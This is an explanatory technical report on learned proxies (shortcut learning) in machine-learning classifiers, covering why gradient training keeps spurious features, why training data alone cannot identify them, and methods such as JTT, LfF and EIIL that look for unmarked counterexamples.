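# Removing learned proxies that fail only outside the training distribution, without counterexamples

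## What is a learned proxy, and what does it mean to have no counterexamples?

People train a machine-learning system by giving it examples with the right answers. The answers come without reasons, so the system may rely on any feature of the input that predicts them, including one that only happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. Such a feature is a learned proxy. The system works well while the coincidence holds and fails in new situations where it doesn't. The usual remedy is to train the system further on counterexamples, which are examples where the proxy predicts the wrong answer. The problem is difficult when nobody has any counterexamples.

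An experiment on chest X-rays is a nearly pure example of the problem. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) took 433 images from PadChest, a public collection of chest radiographs, and trained a classifier to tell cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) from a normal chest. Radiographers take these images with the beam entering through the patient's back (the PA view) or front (the AP view). Without altering any pixels or labels, the researchers selected images so that every cardiomegaly image in the training and validation data was AP and every normal image was PA. Only the test set also included PA images with cardiomegaly and normal AP images.

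| Diagnosis and view | Training images | Validation images | Test images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, AP | 143 | 21 | 29 | 100.0% |
| Normal, PA | 132 | 27 | 28 | 96.4% |
| Cardiomegaly, PA | 0 | 0 | 25 | 40.0% |
| Normal, AP | 0 | 0 | 28 | 39.3% |

The classifier got every training image right and reached 97.9% on the validation set. It scored 98.2% on test images that kept the link between diagnosis and view, but 39.6% on those that broke it.

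Zhang and colleagues built the perfect link themselves. They say that PadChest as a whole has no such link, and they offer the experiment as a motivating example, not as a benchmark. The experiment is also small, with 25 or 28 images in a group, so a single image changes a group's accuracy by about four points. The drop of almost sixty points is still far too large for the small sample to explain. A classifier that used only the view, and always read it correctly, would get all 53 link-breaking images wrong, but this one got 21 right. Either it also used the heart to some extent, or it sometimes misread the view, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figures.

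### The terms, applied to the X-rays

The core feature is the property the task should depend on, and it keeps predicting the answer in new situations. In the PadChest task, it is the size of the heart. The proxy, here the X-ray view, is a feature that predicts the answer in training but not elsewhere. Researchers also call a proxy a shortcut or a spurious feature.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a definition in terms of probability. Split the input into two parts, $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$, and write $y$ for the answer. The second part is spurious if

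$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment},$$

where $\perp$ stands for statistical independence and the bar for "given". In words: during training the view still carries information about the diagnosis for someone who already knows the heart size, and during deployment it carries none. Read strictly, this leaves out an important case. Suppose heart size settled the diagnosis without any error. Then the view would add nothing for someone who knew the heart size, even in training, and it would not count as spurious however heavily a classifier leaned on it. The looser wording, on which a proxy need only predict the answer in training and stop later, covers that case as well.

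Which feature is core depends on what people want from the system. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates this with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. The water in the background is spurious if the classifier should go by the bird's appearance, but if it should go by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's features are spurious. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time near water) from those that arise in collecting the data, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. The PadChest correlation is of the second kind, because it came from how the images were selected. The survey calls a spurious correlation a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it, so a dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a particular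 model ignores.

View and diagnosis agree on all 275 PadChest training images. This is complete correlation, which *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) studies by modifying three standard benchmarks (Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI) until label and proxy coincide. According to the same paper, methods designed for milder correlation should fail under this condition if they have no extra information. A perfect correlation is also no evidence that a feature is the right one to learn. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explicitly allows for spurious correlations with a coefficient of one.

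Data are off-distribution when they come from situations whose statistics differ from those of the training data. The 53 link-breaking images are ordinary radiographs from the same collection, and the classifier was trained on more than a hundred examples of each view and each diagnosis. They are off-distribution only because they pair views with diagnoses in combinations absent from the training data.

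Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure. The classifier was right on 77 of the 110 test images (70%), and that figure would have been higher if the proxy had matched the answer in a larger share of them. Researchers therefore sort the test data into groups, one for each combination of answer and proxy value, and report the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. For the PadChest classifier, this worst-group accuracy is 39.3%, on normal chests in the AP view. Computing it requires a group label for each image that gives its proxy value, which PadChest records in its metadata. Someone who does not know what the proxy is lacks these labels and cannot compute worst-group accuracy.

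A context, or environment, is a source of data with its own relation between proxy and answer. A hospital is one example. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that did well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions. This link between hospital and pneumonia occurred naturally, and it was weaker than the link in the PadChest experiment because a rate of disease makes an answer more likely without determining it.

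### Why a held-out test set does not help

The standard check on a trained model is a held-out test set, made up of examples from the same source that the developers keep out of training. It catches a model that has memorised its training examples without learning anything general, but it cannot catch a proxy that is completely correlated with the intended feature. If the rules "enlarged heart" and "AP view" give the same answer on every image from the source, they have the same accuracy on any sample of those images, whether it contains 48 or a million. In the PadChest experiment, the researchers also used the validation set to pick the best version of the classifier from the training run, which could not favour a classifier that used the heart over one that used the view.

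A partial correlation is easier to handle than a perfect one, but it is still risky. If 5% of the images break the correlation, a rule that uses only the proxy scores 95%, and many developers would be satisfied with that.

Geirhos and colleagues make the same point with a toy task in which a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task, because the network could use shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing on new pictures of the same kind cannot show which rule it learned. When the researchers changed the pictures so that location no longer predicted category, the network did no better than random guessing, so it had been using location. A test that varied only the size of the shapes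 would detect a network that counted pixels but not one that used location. An off-distribution test detects a proxy only if it breaks the correlation between that proxy and the correct label, so its designer needs some idea of what to vary.

This kind of test is more than a century old. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to read, count and calculate, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In his report *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not. Hans tapped the right numeral in 98% of trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% when he did not. For sums, the counts were 29 of 31 and 3 of 31. The horse was reacting to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unknowingly when he reached the correct tap. Pfungst's explanation of how Hans learned this is conjecture,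 but it closely fits the pattern of a learned proxy. In his account, the owner rewarded correct answers with carrots, and the owner's involuntary movement was the one thing that stayed constant as the pins, balls and words changed. Machine-learning researchers later used the horse's name for models with the same fault. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues grouped this label with "dataset bias" and several others under the name "shortcut learning".

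### What counts as a counterexample

A counterexample is an example in which the proxy gives the wrong answer and the label or reward shows that it is wrong. Examples include a healthy chest in the AP view labeled "normal" and an enlarged heart in the PA view labeled "cardiomegaly". An unlabeled image of a healthy chest in the AP view also has the unusual pairing, but it isn't a counterexample because nothing attached to it shows that "cardiomegaly" would be a mistake.

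A "negative example" usually means a member of the negative class, the cases in which the condition is absent, and it need not be a counterexample. The PadChest training set had 132 negatives, all normal chests, but none was a counterexample, because all 132 were PA. Ten thousand more normal chests in the PA view would have left the view as good a predictor as before. An enlarged heart in the PA view is a counterexample even though it belongs to the positive class.

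*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses a closely related notion, the conflicting sample, and treats a feature as a shortcut only relative to another feature. A model's performance on conflicting samples shows which of the two features it wrongly relies on more. To make this comparison, someone must first specify both features.

In trained agents, which choose actions and receive rewards, the same pattern appears as a wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that earned rewards in training only for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following an expert bot. At test time, a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order replaced the expert, and the agent kept following it even as the rewards turned negative.

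### What a corrector may have instead

Someone who wants to correct the PadChest classifier, and has no stock of counterexamples, may still have one of five other things.

- A few unmarked counterexamples. A handful of healthy AP chests might sit among the training images, correctly labelled, without anyone knowing which they are. This relaxes complete correlation slightly. Many of the detection methods in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* depend on it, usually together with the assumption that the proxy is easier to learn than the core feature.
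- Clean data, meaning correctly labelled examples in which the proxy does not occur. Every radiograph has some view, so the X-rays illustrate this badly. In another experiment Zhang and colleagues put a small square patch on training pictures of cars, and there the clean data are cars without the patch. Such pictures are evidence that a car needs no patch. They contain no evidence that a horse with a patch is still a horse.
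- Unlabelled target inputs, which come from the new situation without answers or rewards. An example would be a batch of X-rays from a clinic that also takes AP pictures of healthy people, before any radiologist has read them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* relies on inputs of this kind.
- A human who can name the proxy or judge features. A radiologist who learns that the classifier goes by the view knows that this is wrong without seeing one misclassified image. Some methods in the survey make use of this by showing experts heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the output.
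- Several contexts, such as labelled images from hospitals that use the AP view differently. If one hospital routinely takes AP pictures of healthy people, its archive contains outright counterexamples to the rule that another hospital's data suggest. The link may also differ only in strength from place to place. If it is equally perfect everywhere, more hospitals add nothing.

The list suggests an order for this report. The first topic is why training settles on the proxy, since every correction has to counteract that mechanism. The sections after it cover whether the training data alone could ever distinguish the proxy from the core feature, and then how to detect a proxy, because a radiologist cannot reject a feature that nobody has noticed. The removal methods come next. They rely on a proxy that someone has already named, counterexamples that people or models make when real ones are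 unavailable, clean or approved examples, unlabelled target inputs, or labelled data from several contexts. Their results make it possible to ask how much a small number of real counterexamples would have achieved instead.

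## Why does training keep a proxy when a better feature is available?

Heart size fits the label of every PadChest training image as well as the view does, yet the classifier mostly followed the view when the two disagreed. The labels don't explain this preference, so it must come from how training works. A model with only two input numbers is enough to show how.

### Two features that always agree

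Let the correct answer $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. Each input has two numbers, the core feature $x_1 = ay$ and the proxy $x_2 = by$, where the positive constants $a$ and $b$ are the sizes of the features. Every training example is then either $(a, b)$ with the answer $+1$ or $(-a, -b)$ with the answer $-1$, so the two features are completely correlated. A linear classifier with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ answers with the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its margin on an example, $m = y(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$, is positive if it answers correctly.

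Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. For the usual logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, the step on any training example is

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{1+e^{m}}\; y\,(x_1, x_2) = \frac{\eta}{1+e^{m}}\,(a, b),$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. The fraction changes during training, but the direction is always $(a, b)$. Weights that start at zero therefore stay proportional to $(a, b)$, and weights that start elsewhere approach that direction as the steps add up.

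On a new example with the proxy reversed, $(ay, -by)$, the weights $(a, b)$ give a margin of $a^2 - b^2$. The sizes are squared because a larger feature gets a larger weight, which then multiplies a larger input. For $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the margin is $-3$, so the classifier gets the example wrong. The weights $(1, 0)$, which use only the core feature, would have classified this example and every training example correctly.

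*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent tends towards the maximum-margin direction, which is the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The loss has no term for length, so this preference comes from gradient descent itself. In our example, the core feature alone needs a weight vector of length 1 to reach that margin, while $(0.2, 0.4)$ reaches it with a length of 0.45. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Savarese and colleagues, 2018) finds the same limit for linear networks of any depth. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives the same comparison of squares in a model that also allows several proxies.

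Soudry and colleagues warn that other optimisers, such as Adam, lead to different solutions. Adam adapts the step size for each weight, so in the two-feature model it would move both weights at about the same pace, towards $(1, 1)$. The reversed example would then have a margin of $a - b = -1$, so the model would still misclassify it.

### Two features that are sometimes wrong

If the features are noisy, reliability matters instead of size. Suppose the core feature indicates the right answer in 75% of training examples and the proxy in 85%, with independent errors. Write $z_c$ and $z_p$ for the answers they indicate, each $+1$ or $-1$. If both answers are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

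$$\log\frac{P(y=+1 \mid z_c, z_p)}{P(y=-1 \mid z_c, z_p)} = z_c \log\frac{0.75}{0.25} + z_p \log\frac{0.85}{0.15} = 1.10\,z_c + 1.73\,z_p.$$

With unlimited data, logistic regression learns exactly these log-odds, as Alavi shows. The sizes of the features don't affect the result, because a feature that is twice as large gets half the weight. Whenever the two features disagree, the classifier follows the proxy, because 1.73 is greater than 1.10. It is therefore right 85% of the time in training. If the proxy is right only by chance in a new situation, the classifier is right half the time, while the core feature alone would still be right 75% of the time.

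In this case the proxy is the better guide on the training data, and the core feature is better only in the new situation. Counterexamples make up 15% of the training data, but examples in which only the proxy is right outnumber those in which only the core feature is right by almost two to one.

Coloured MNIST is a common test built from handwritten digits. The core feature is the digit's shape, which agrees with the label 75% of the time because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Colour, the proxy, agrees with the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data and 80% in the other. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained an ordinary network on the combined data. Its accuracy was 91.1% in training and 23.7% on a test set where colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. An ideal learner that knew only the training distribution would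 also have followed colour, so the failure can be explained without any special flaw in neural networks.

### Why more training does not remove the proxy

When the features always agree, the fraction $1/(1+e^m)$ in each step falls from 0.5 at a margin $m$ of 0 to about 0.007 at a margin of 5 and about 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Once the classifier gets its training examples right by a comfortable margin, almost no gradient is left to change it. In the general case that Soudry and colleagues analyse, the loss after $t$ steps shrinks like $1/t$, but the distance between the weights' direction and its limit shrinks only like $1/\log t$.

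The small steps that remain do not help either, since they still point along $(a, b)$. A million more examples of the same kind would only add more steps in that direction. Smaller batches or a different loss would not change the direction, as long as the loss depends only on the classifier's scores on the training examples. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, shrinks both weights by the same factor.

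An example with $x_2 = 0$ also leaves the proxy's weight $w_2$ unchanged, because the step for $w_2$ is a multiple of $x_2$. This is the basic obstacle to removing a proxy by fine-tuning on clean data, where the proxy is missing.

### Why rare counterexamples can fail to help

In the two-feature model, a single counterexample changes the limit of training. The shortest weights that give both the ordinary examples and the counterexample a margin of 1 are $(1/a, 0)$, which ignore the proxy. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts from this observation and identifies two reasons why classifiers still rely on proxies when the training data include counterexamples and the core feature is perfectly reliable.

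One reason is that training removes a proxy slowly. Early in training, all examples have about the same loss and contribute equally, so the majority, where the proxy agrees with the label, gives the proxy a positive weight. Later steps should remove that weight, but by then the gradients are small. The proxy's contribution relative to the core feature's falls only like $1/\log t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, such as from a thousand to a million. To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a training set with equal numbers of images where the proxy agreed and conflicted with the label, then duplicated the agreeing ones until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates leave the maximum-margin solution unchanged, yet the networks came to depend more on the proxy.

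The other cause is the variety of real examples. A classifier needs a longer weight vector to fit many different images than to fit a few, as measured on handwritten digits. The solution with the shortest weight vector therefore uses the proxy to classify most examples and the other features mainly to classify the few counterexamples. If fitting the counterexamples alone takes a weight vector only 1% as long as fitting everything does, a proxy of size 1 provably gets a weight of at least 0.8. Reversing the proxy then lowers the margin by at least 1.6, enough to turn a margin of 1 into an error.

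In an extreme case, a linear classifier relied on a proxy even though a perfect feature was available (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*). Each input had 300 numbers: a core feature of size 1 that always matched the answer, a proxy of size 10 that matched it in 90% of training examples, and 298 numbers of noise. The classifier got all 1,000 training examples right, including the roughly 100 counterexamples where the proxy was wrong, but scored below 40% on test data where the proxy matched the answer only 10% of the time. It had used the proxy for most training examples and fitted the counterexamples using their individual noise, which doesn't help with new ones. It did this with only 300 weights for 1,000 examples, although this kind of memorisation is often blamed on models having more parameters than examples.

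Puli and colleagues conclude that maximising the margin is the wrong preference for such tasks. They prove that, in their set-up, a classifier with the same margin on every training example must use only the core feature. That proof depends on the counterexamples in the data. Under complete correlation, the weights $(a, b)$ already give every training example the same margin, so a loss that rewards equal margins would not correct them.

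### What makes a feature win in a neural network

In the two-feature model with perfect agreement, training favored the proxy because it was larger. Neural networks can combine their inputs in far more complicated ways, and researchers have looked for the property that determines which features training favors in these networks.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) proposes that training keeps the proxy because it is simpler. By its measure, a feature is simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to get the best accuracy from it. In one of the paper's datasets, each image stacks a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, with a zero and a car in one class and a one and a truck in the other. Four standard image networks all learned to classify by the digit. Randomly swapping the photographs did not change their accuracy,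 although one of the networks reached 95.4% when it had to work from the photographs alone.

Networks preferred the simple feature even when it was less reliable. In a synthetic dataset, a simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of several complex features allowed 100%. Networks trained on all the features used only the simple one and reached about 95% on test data. When the simple feature was removed, the same kinds of network reached 100%. The log-odds calculation favors the more reliable feature, so it doesn't explain this result, in which the training method did worse than the data allowed. However, these results all come from datasets designed to make simplicity measurable. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute the reliance on such semi-synthetic data to the lack of a general definition of a feature, and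 give a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

One explanation, gradient starvation, is that the network learns the proxy first. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Once a network classifies an example correctly by a feature it learned early, that example contributes little gradient, so slower features lose the signal they need. Pezeshki and colleagues later defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens for two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled, in networks wide enough to behave as if linear in their parameters.

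They illustrate it with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book could learn chess or learn to follow the arrows. Either would give zero training loss, but following the arrows is quicker to learn. The book also contains information about how to play, but once the network follows the arrows and its loss reaches zero, there is no gradient left for it to learn from that information.

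Their experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is better evidence for starvation than Coloured MNIST is. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the hair is visible, so the core feature should suffice. Sex is the proxy, since only 1,387 of about 162,000 training pictures show blond men. An ordinary network's accuracy was 94.6% on average but only 40.4% on the worst group. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the margins from growing until the gradient disappears, raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2%. The gain fits the theory, but it came from data with more than a thousand counterexamples. In the two-feature model with complete correlation, the same penalty would not change the direction $(a, b)$.

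Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right answer, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data in which they could set each independently. With a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a proxy that was right 85% of the time, networks relied on the proxy more than the best possible classifier does once the proxy was 64 times larger in scale. The best possible classifier also uses the proxy when that helps. Deeper networks showed a stronger bias toward the proxy.

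Linear models showed almost no bias by size. This is consistent with the result $a^2 - b^2$ because Hermann and colleagues used overlapping classes that no linear classifier could separate perfectly. This is the noisy case, where sizes cancel. Their nonlinear networks were biased by size even in this case, and a mathematical approximation of wide two-layer networks showed the same difference between linear and nonlinear networks.

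They also found signs that availability matters in photographs. In Waterbirds, where the bird is the core feature and the background is the proxy, they removed patches of the background, took out its colour or enlarged the bird. Each change improved accuracy on pictures whose background didn't match the bird. Even the number of pixels a feature covers can therefore affect whether a network uses it.

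The most recent account, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, models training as a game in which each example is a player. An example can push the network's parameters in one of two directions, one that mainly trains a core subnetwork and one that mainly trains a shortcut subnetwork. Its payoff is the drop in its own loss, and more examples adopt the direction with the higher payoff. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which every example pushes in the core direction and one in which every example pushes in the shortcut direction. According to the analysis, training on the full dataset at every step favours the shortcut outcome, whereas the randomness of small batches favours the core one. Experiments on Coloured MNIST were consistent with this, as smaller batches reduced the bias and adding noise to the images increased it. The network learned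 colour quickly, and shape became dominant only later.

The theory assumes that the two subnetworks exist and share no parts, which is a strong assumption for a real network. It also requires examples that can produce different update directions. If every example is a copy of $\pm(a, b)$, a batch of ten gives the same update direction as a batch of ten thousand.

### Is the core feature still in the network?

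A network that relies on the proxy may still compute the core feature. In the two-feature model, the core feature has weight $a$, but the proxy outweighs it when the two disagree. If deep networks are similar, a corrector only has to change how the network uses its existing features, which is much easier than teaching it a new one.

Last-layer retraining tests whether a network has learned the core feature as well as the proxy. The last layer of a typical classifier is a linear model applied to the features that the earlier layers compute. Researchers freeze the earlier layers and fit a new last layer on data where the proxy no longer predicts the answer. If the new classifier does well on the worst group, the frozen layers must already have carried usable information about the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson stated their result in the title of their 2022 paper, *Last Layer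 Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Alavi lists their method, deep feature reweighting, among those that reduce reliance on known shortcuts, and notes that such methods need group labels for training or validation. The balanced data used for retraining also contain counterexamples, so the method gives good evidence about what a network has learned but can't help someone who has no counterexamples.

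Coloured MNIST offers a weaker hint. Pezeshki and colleagues' ordinary network scored 9.4% on test images that had the misleading colour but no digit, and 23.9% when the digits were put back. The network may have used the shapes to get some of those answers right. But its score would have risen by a similar amount if it had departed from the colour at random in about one image in six. Its training accuracy was 91.1%, above the roughly 85% that colour alone can give, which suggests that it had memorised some examples.

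The results of Shah and colleagues suggest the opposite. They proved that training a network with one hidden layer hardly changes the weights on the complex feature from their random starting values. In their experiments, shuffling the complex features changed neither the network's answers nor the distribution of its scores. A feature that does not affect the output could still be present in the hidden layers, but training has not amplified it. So whether a corrector can rely on finding the core feature inside a network probably depends on how much training developed that feature before the network came to rely on the proxy. Complete correlation is the least favourable case, because no training example requires the core feature.

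## Can the training data alone show which feature is the proxy?

When the features are completely correlated, the training data cannot show which one is the proxy. Many datasets contain examples where the features disagree, but *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even these examples cannot identify the proxy without an added assumption or information from outside the data.

### One dataset, two possible origins

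Their example has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and an answer $Y$. Each is either 0 or 1, and the two answers are equally common. The data contain four kinds of example:

| Features that match $Y$ | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Only $X_1$ | 11.25% |
| Only $X_2$ | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Two processes could have produced this table. Each draws half of the examples from one context and half from another, and the pooled data don't record which context each example came from.

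Suppose first that $X_1$ is the stable feature. A coin toss sets $X_1$, and $Y$ copies it with probability 0.75 in both contexts. $X_2$ then copies $Y$ with probability 0.8 in one context and 0.9 in the other, which averages 0.85. The probability that both features match $Y$ is therefore $0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375$, as in the top row. The probabilities in the other rows are $0.75 \times 0.15 = 0.1125$, $0.25 \times 0.85 = 0.2125$ and $0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.0375$.

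Now suppose $X_2$ is the stable feature. A coin toss sets $X_2$, and $Y$ copies it with probability 0.85 in both contexts. $X_1$ copies $Y$ with probability 0.8 in one context and 0.7 in the other, which averages 0.75. The probability that both features match $Y$ is $0.85 \times 0.75$, the same product as before, and the other three rows are also the same.

A classifier trained on the pooled data cannot suit both processes. In a new context where the unstable feature matches the answer only 10% of the time, a classifier that uses $X_1$ will be right 75% of the time if $X_1$ is the stable feature, and 10% of the time if it isn't. More data would not help, since even an infinite sample would only give the four shares exactly.

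The features often disagree in this dataset, with $X_2$ wrong in 15% of examples and $X_1$ in 25%. But recognising a counterexample requires already knowing which feature is the proxy. An example in which only $X_1$ matches the label is a counterexample if $X_2$ is the proxy, but if $X_2$ is the core feature, then the core feature just happens to be wrong in that example.

Context labels would show which feature is the proxy. If $X_1$ is stable, it matches the answer 75% of the time in both contexts, while the rate for $X_2$ changes from 80% to 90%. If $X_2$ is stable, its rate stays at 85% and the rate for $X_1$ changes. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method for data already sorted by context, uses this difference.

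### The theorem and its reach

Lin and colleagues treat the direct causes of the answer as its invariant features, their term for core features. Write $X_v$ for the invariant features and $X_s$ for the spurious ones. The theorem starts from any joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ pooled from several contexts, with a mild condition on the spurious features. It states that another division of the features into $X'_v$ and $X'_s$ always exists such that

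$$X'_v \neq X_v, \qquad X'_v \cap X_s \neq \varnothing,$$

and such that a process with $X'_v$ as its invariant features generates exactly the same $P(X, Y)$. In words, some other process would have produced the same data, and in that process at least one of the spurious features is a core feature.

A proxy can match the label in every training example, so reliability alone cannot show which feature is the core one. Suppose radiologists draw a small mark on each X-ray after they find an enlarged heart. The mark would match the diagnosis perfectly in the archive but be missing from every new patient's image. If one feature matches the label in every training example and another in only 95%, treating the first as the core feature is often sensible, but it assumes that the core feature is perfectly reliable in training. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim,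 2025) makes this assumption by defining core features as present in all samples and fully predictive.

Knowledge of causes would help, but a dataset doesn't supply it. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that training data are usually a static snapshot, so researchers can't change a feature and see how the answer changes. It also describes a case where causal knowledge would not be enough to identify the proxy. The tide correlates with the brightness of the night because the moon's phase affects both. Changing the tide would not change the light, so the correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but it is stable and could be useful for prediction.

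### A test on coloured digits and their mirror image

Coloured MNIST follows the process in which $X_1$ is stable, with the digit's shape as $X_1$ and its colour as $X_2$. Lin and colleagues built MCOLOR, a dataset that swaps these roles, so colour is the core feature and shape is the proxy. Shape, colour and label have the same joint distribution in both training sets. In each test set, the proxy matches the label only 10% of the time.

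They compared ordinary training and IRM with two methods that need no context labels. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduced EIIL, which is designed to reconstruct contexts from pooled data. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) introduced LfF, which is designed to give more weight to examples that a biased network gets wrong.

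| Method | Context labels? | Test accuracy, Coloured MNIST (shape is core) | Test accuracy, MCOLOR (colour is core) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the core feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |

A classifier using only shape would score about 75% on Coloured MNIST and 10% on MCOLOR, while one using only colour would score about 10% and 85%. EIIL's scores are close to those of the shape classifier, and ERM's and LfF's are close to those of the colour classifier. Each of these three methods learned much the same rule from both training sets, as expected when the sets are statistically alike, so each failed on one of the tests. Only IRM, which had the context labels, did well on both.

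In their own experiments on Coloured MNIST, Creager and colleagues measured 68.4% accuracy for EIIL and 65.5% for IRM, even though IRM had context labels and EIIL did not. The MCOLOR result shows that EIIL did well there because it has a built-in preference that happens to suit coloured digits. The same preference makes it fail when colour is the feature that matters.

Any method that succeeds without outside information must therefore assume something about what proxies are like. Lin and colleagues don't object to such assumptions, but they ask researchers to state them. The most common assumption is that a network learns the proxy before the core feature. If so, the training examples it gets wrong early on will be mostly those where the proxy points to the wrong answer. These examples are correctly labeled, so a correction method only has to find them and give them more influence.

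### How the methods look for unmarked counterexamples

The usual test for these methods is Waterbirds, a dataset whose 4,795 training pictures each place a bird from one photograph on a background from another. Most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) reports that the background matches the bird in 94.97% of the training pictures. The other pictures, about 5% or roughly 240, are counterexamples. Only 56 of them show waterbirds on land, the group on which classifiers usually do worst.

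**Learning from Failure** trains two networks side by side, one of them deliberately biased. The biased network's loss is $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. For $q = 0.7$, an example with $p = 0.99$ keeps almost its full influence, while one with $p = 0.05$ keeps about an eighth. The network therefore concentrates on examples it already gets right, which strengthens whatever it learned first.

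The second network is the one intended for use. It trains on the same examples with the weight

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D},$$

where $\ell_B$ is the biased network's ordinary loss on the example and $\ell_D$ is the second network's. Take a waterbird on water to which the biased network gives a probability of 0.99 and the second network 0.6. The losses are 0.01 and 0.51, so the weight is 0.02. For a waterbird on land with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.4, the losses are 3.0 and 0.92 and the weight is 0.77. This picture has about forty times the influence of the other.

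**Just Train Twice** (JTT) is simpler. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes through the data and collect every training example it gets wrong. They call this collection the error set, $E$. Then they train a new model on the loss

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i,$$

which amounts to repeating each example in the error set $\lambda$ times. The length of the first training run matters. On Waterbirds, between 40 and 60 passes worked well. A model that trains for too long fits everything and may leave the error set empty.

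Duplicating training examples doesn't change a linear model's maximum-margin solution, so it can help such a model only if training stops early or a penalty keeps the weights small. Liu and colleagues found that JTT and similar methods are sensitive to both choices.

**EIIL** sorts the examples into two artificial contexts. It starts with a reference model, usually one from ordinary training, and writes $\Phi(x)$ for that model's output on input $x$. It then searches for the division into contexts $e_1$ and $e_2$ that most strongly violates the condition

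$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_2] \quad \text{for every } h.$$

Suppose the reference model uses only the background. Among pictures with water, the most extreme division puts the waterbirds in one context and the landbirds in the other. If the search also groups landbirds on land with the waterbirds on water, and waterbirds on land with the landbirds on water, one context contains every picture where bird and background agree, and the other contains all the counterexamples. Creager and colleagues prove that this division is the best possible for a reference model that uses only the proxy. A second training method then looks for a rule that works in both contexts, so it cannot rely on the background.

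For Waterbirds, that second method was group DRO, which trains a model to lower its loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Group DRO normally needs a group label for every training example, and the artificial contexts are meant to replace those labels.

| Method | Group labels on the training data? | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 72.6% | Liu and colleagues |
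| LfF | No | 78.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| JTT | No | 86.7% | Liu and colleagues |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | Liu and colleagues |
| ERM | No | 60.3% | Creager and colleagues |
| EIIL | No | 78.7% | Creager and colleagues |
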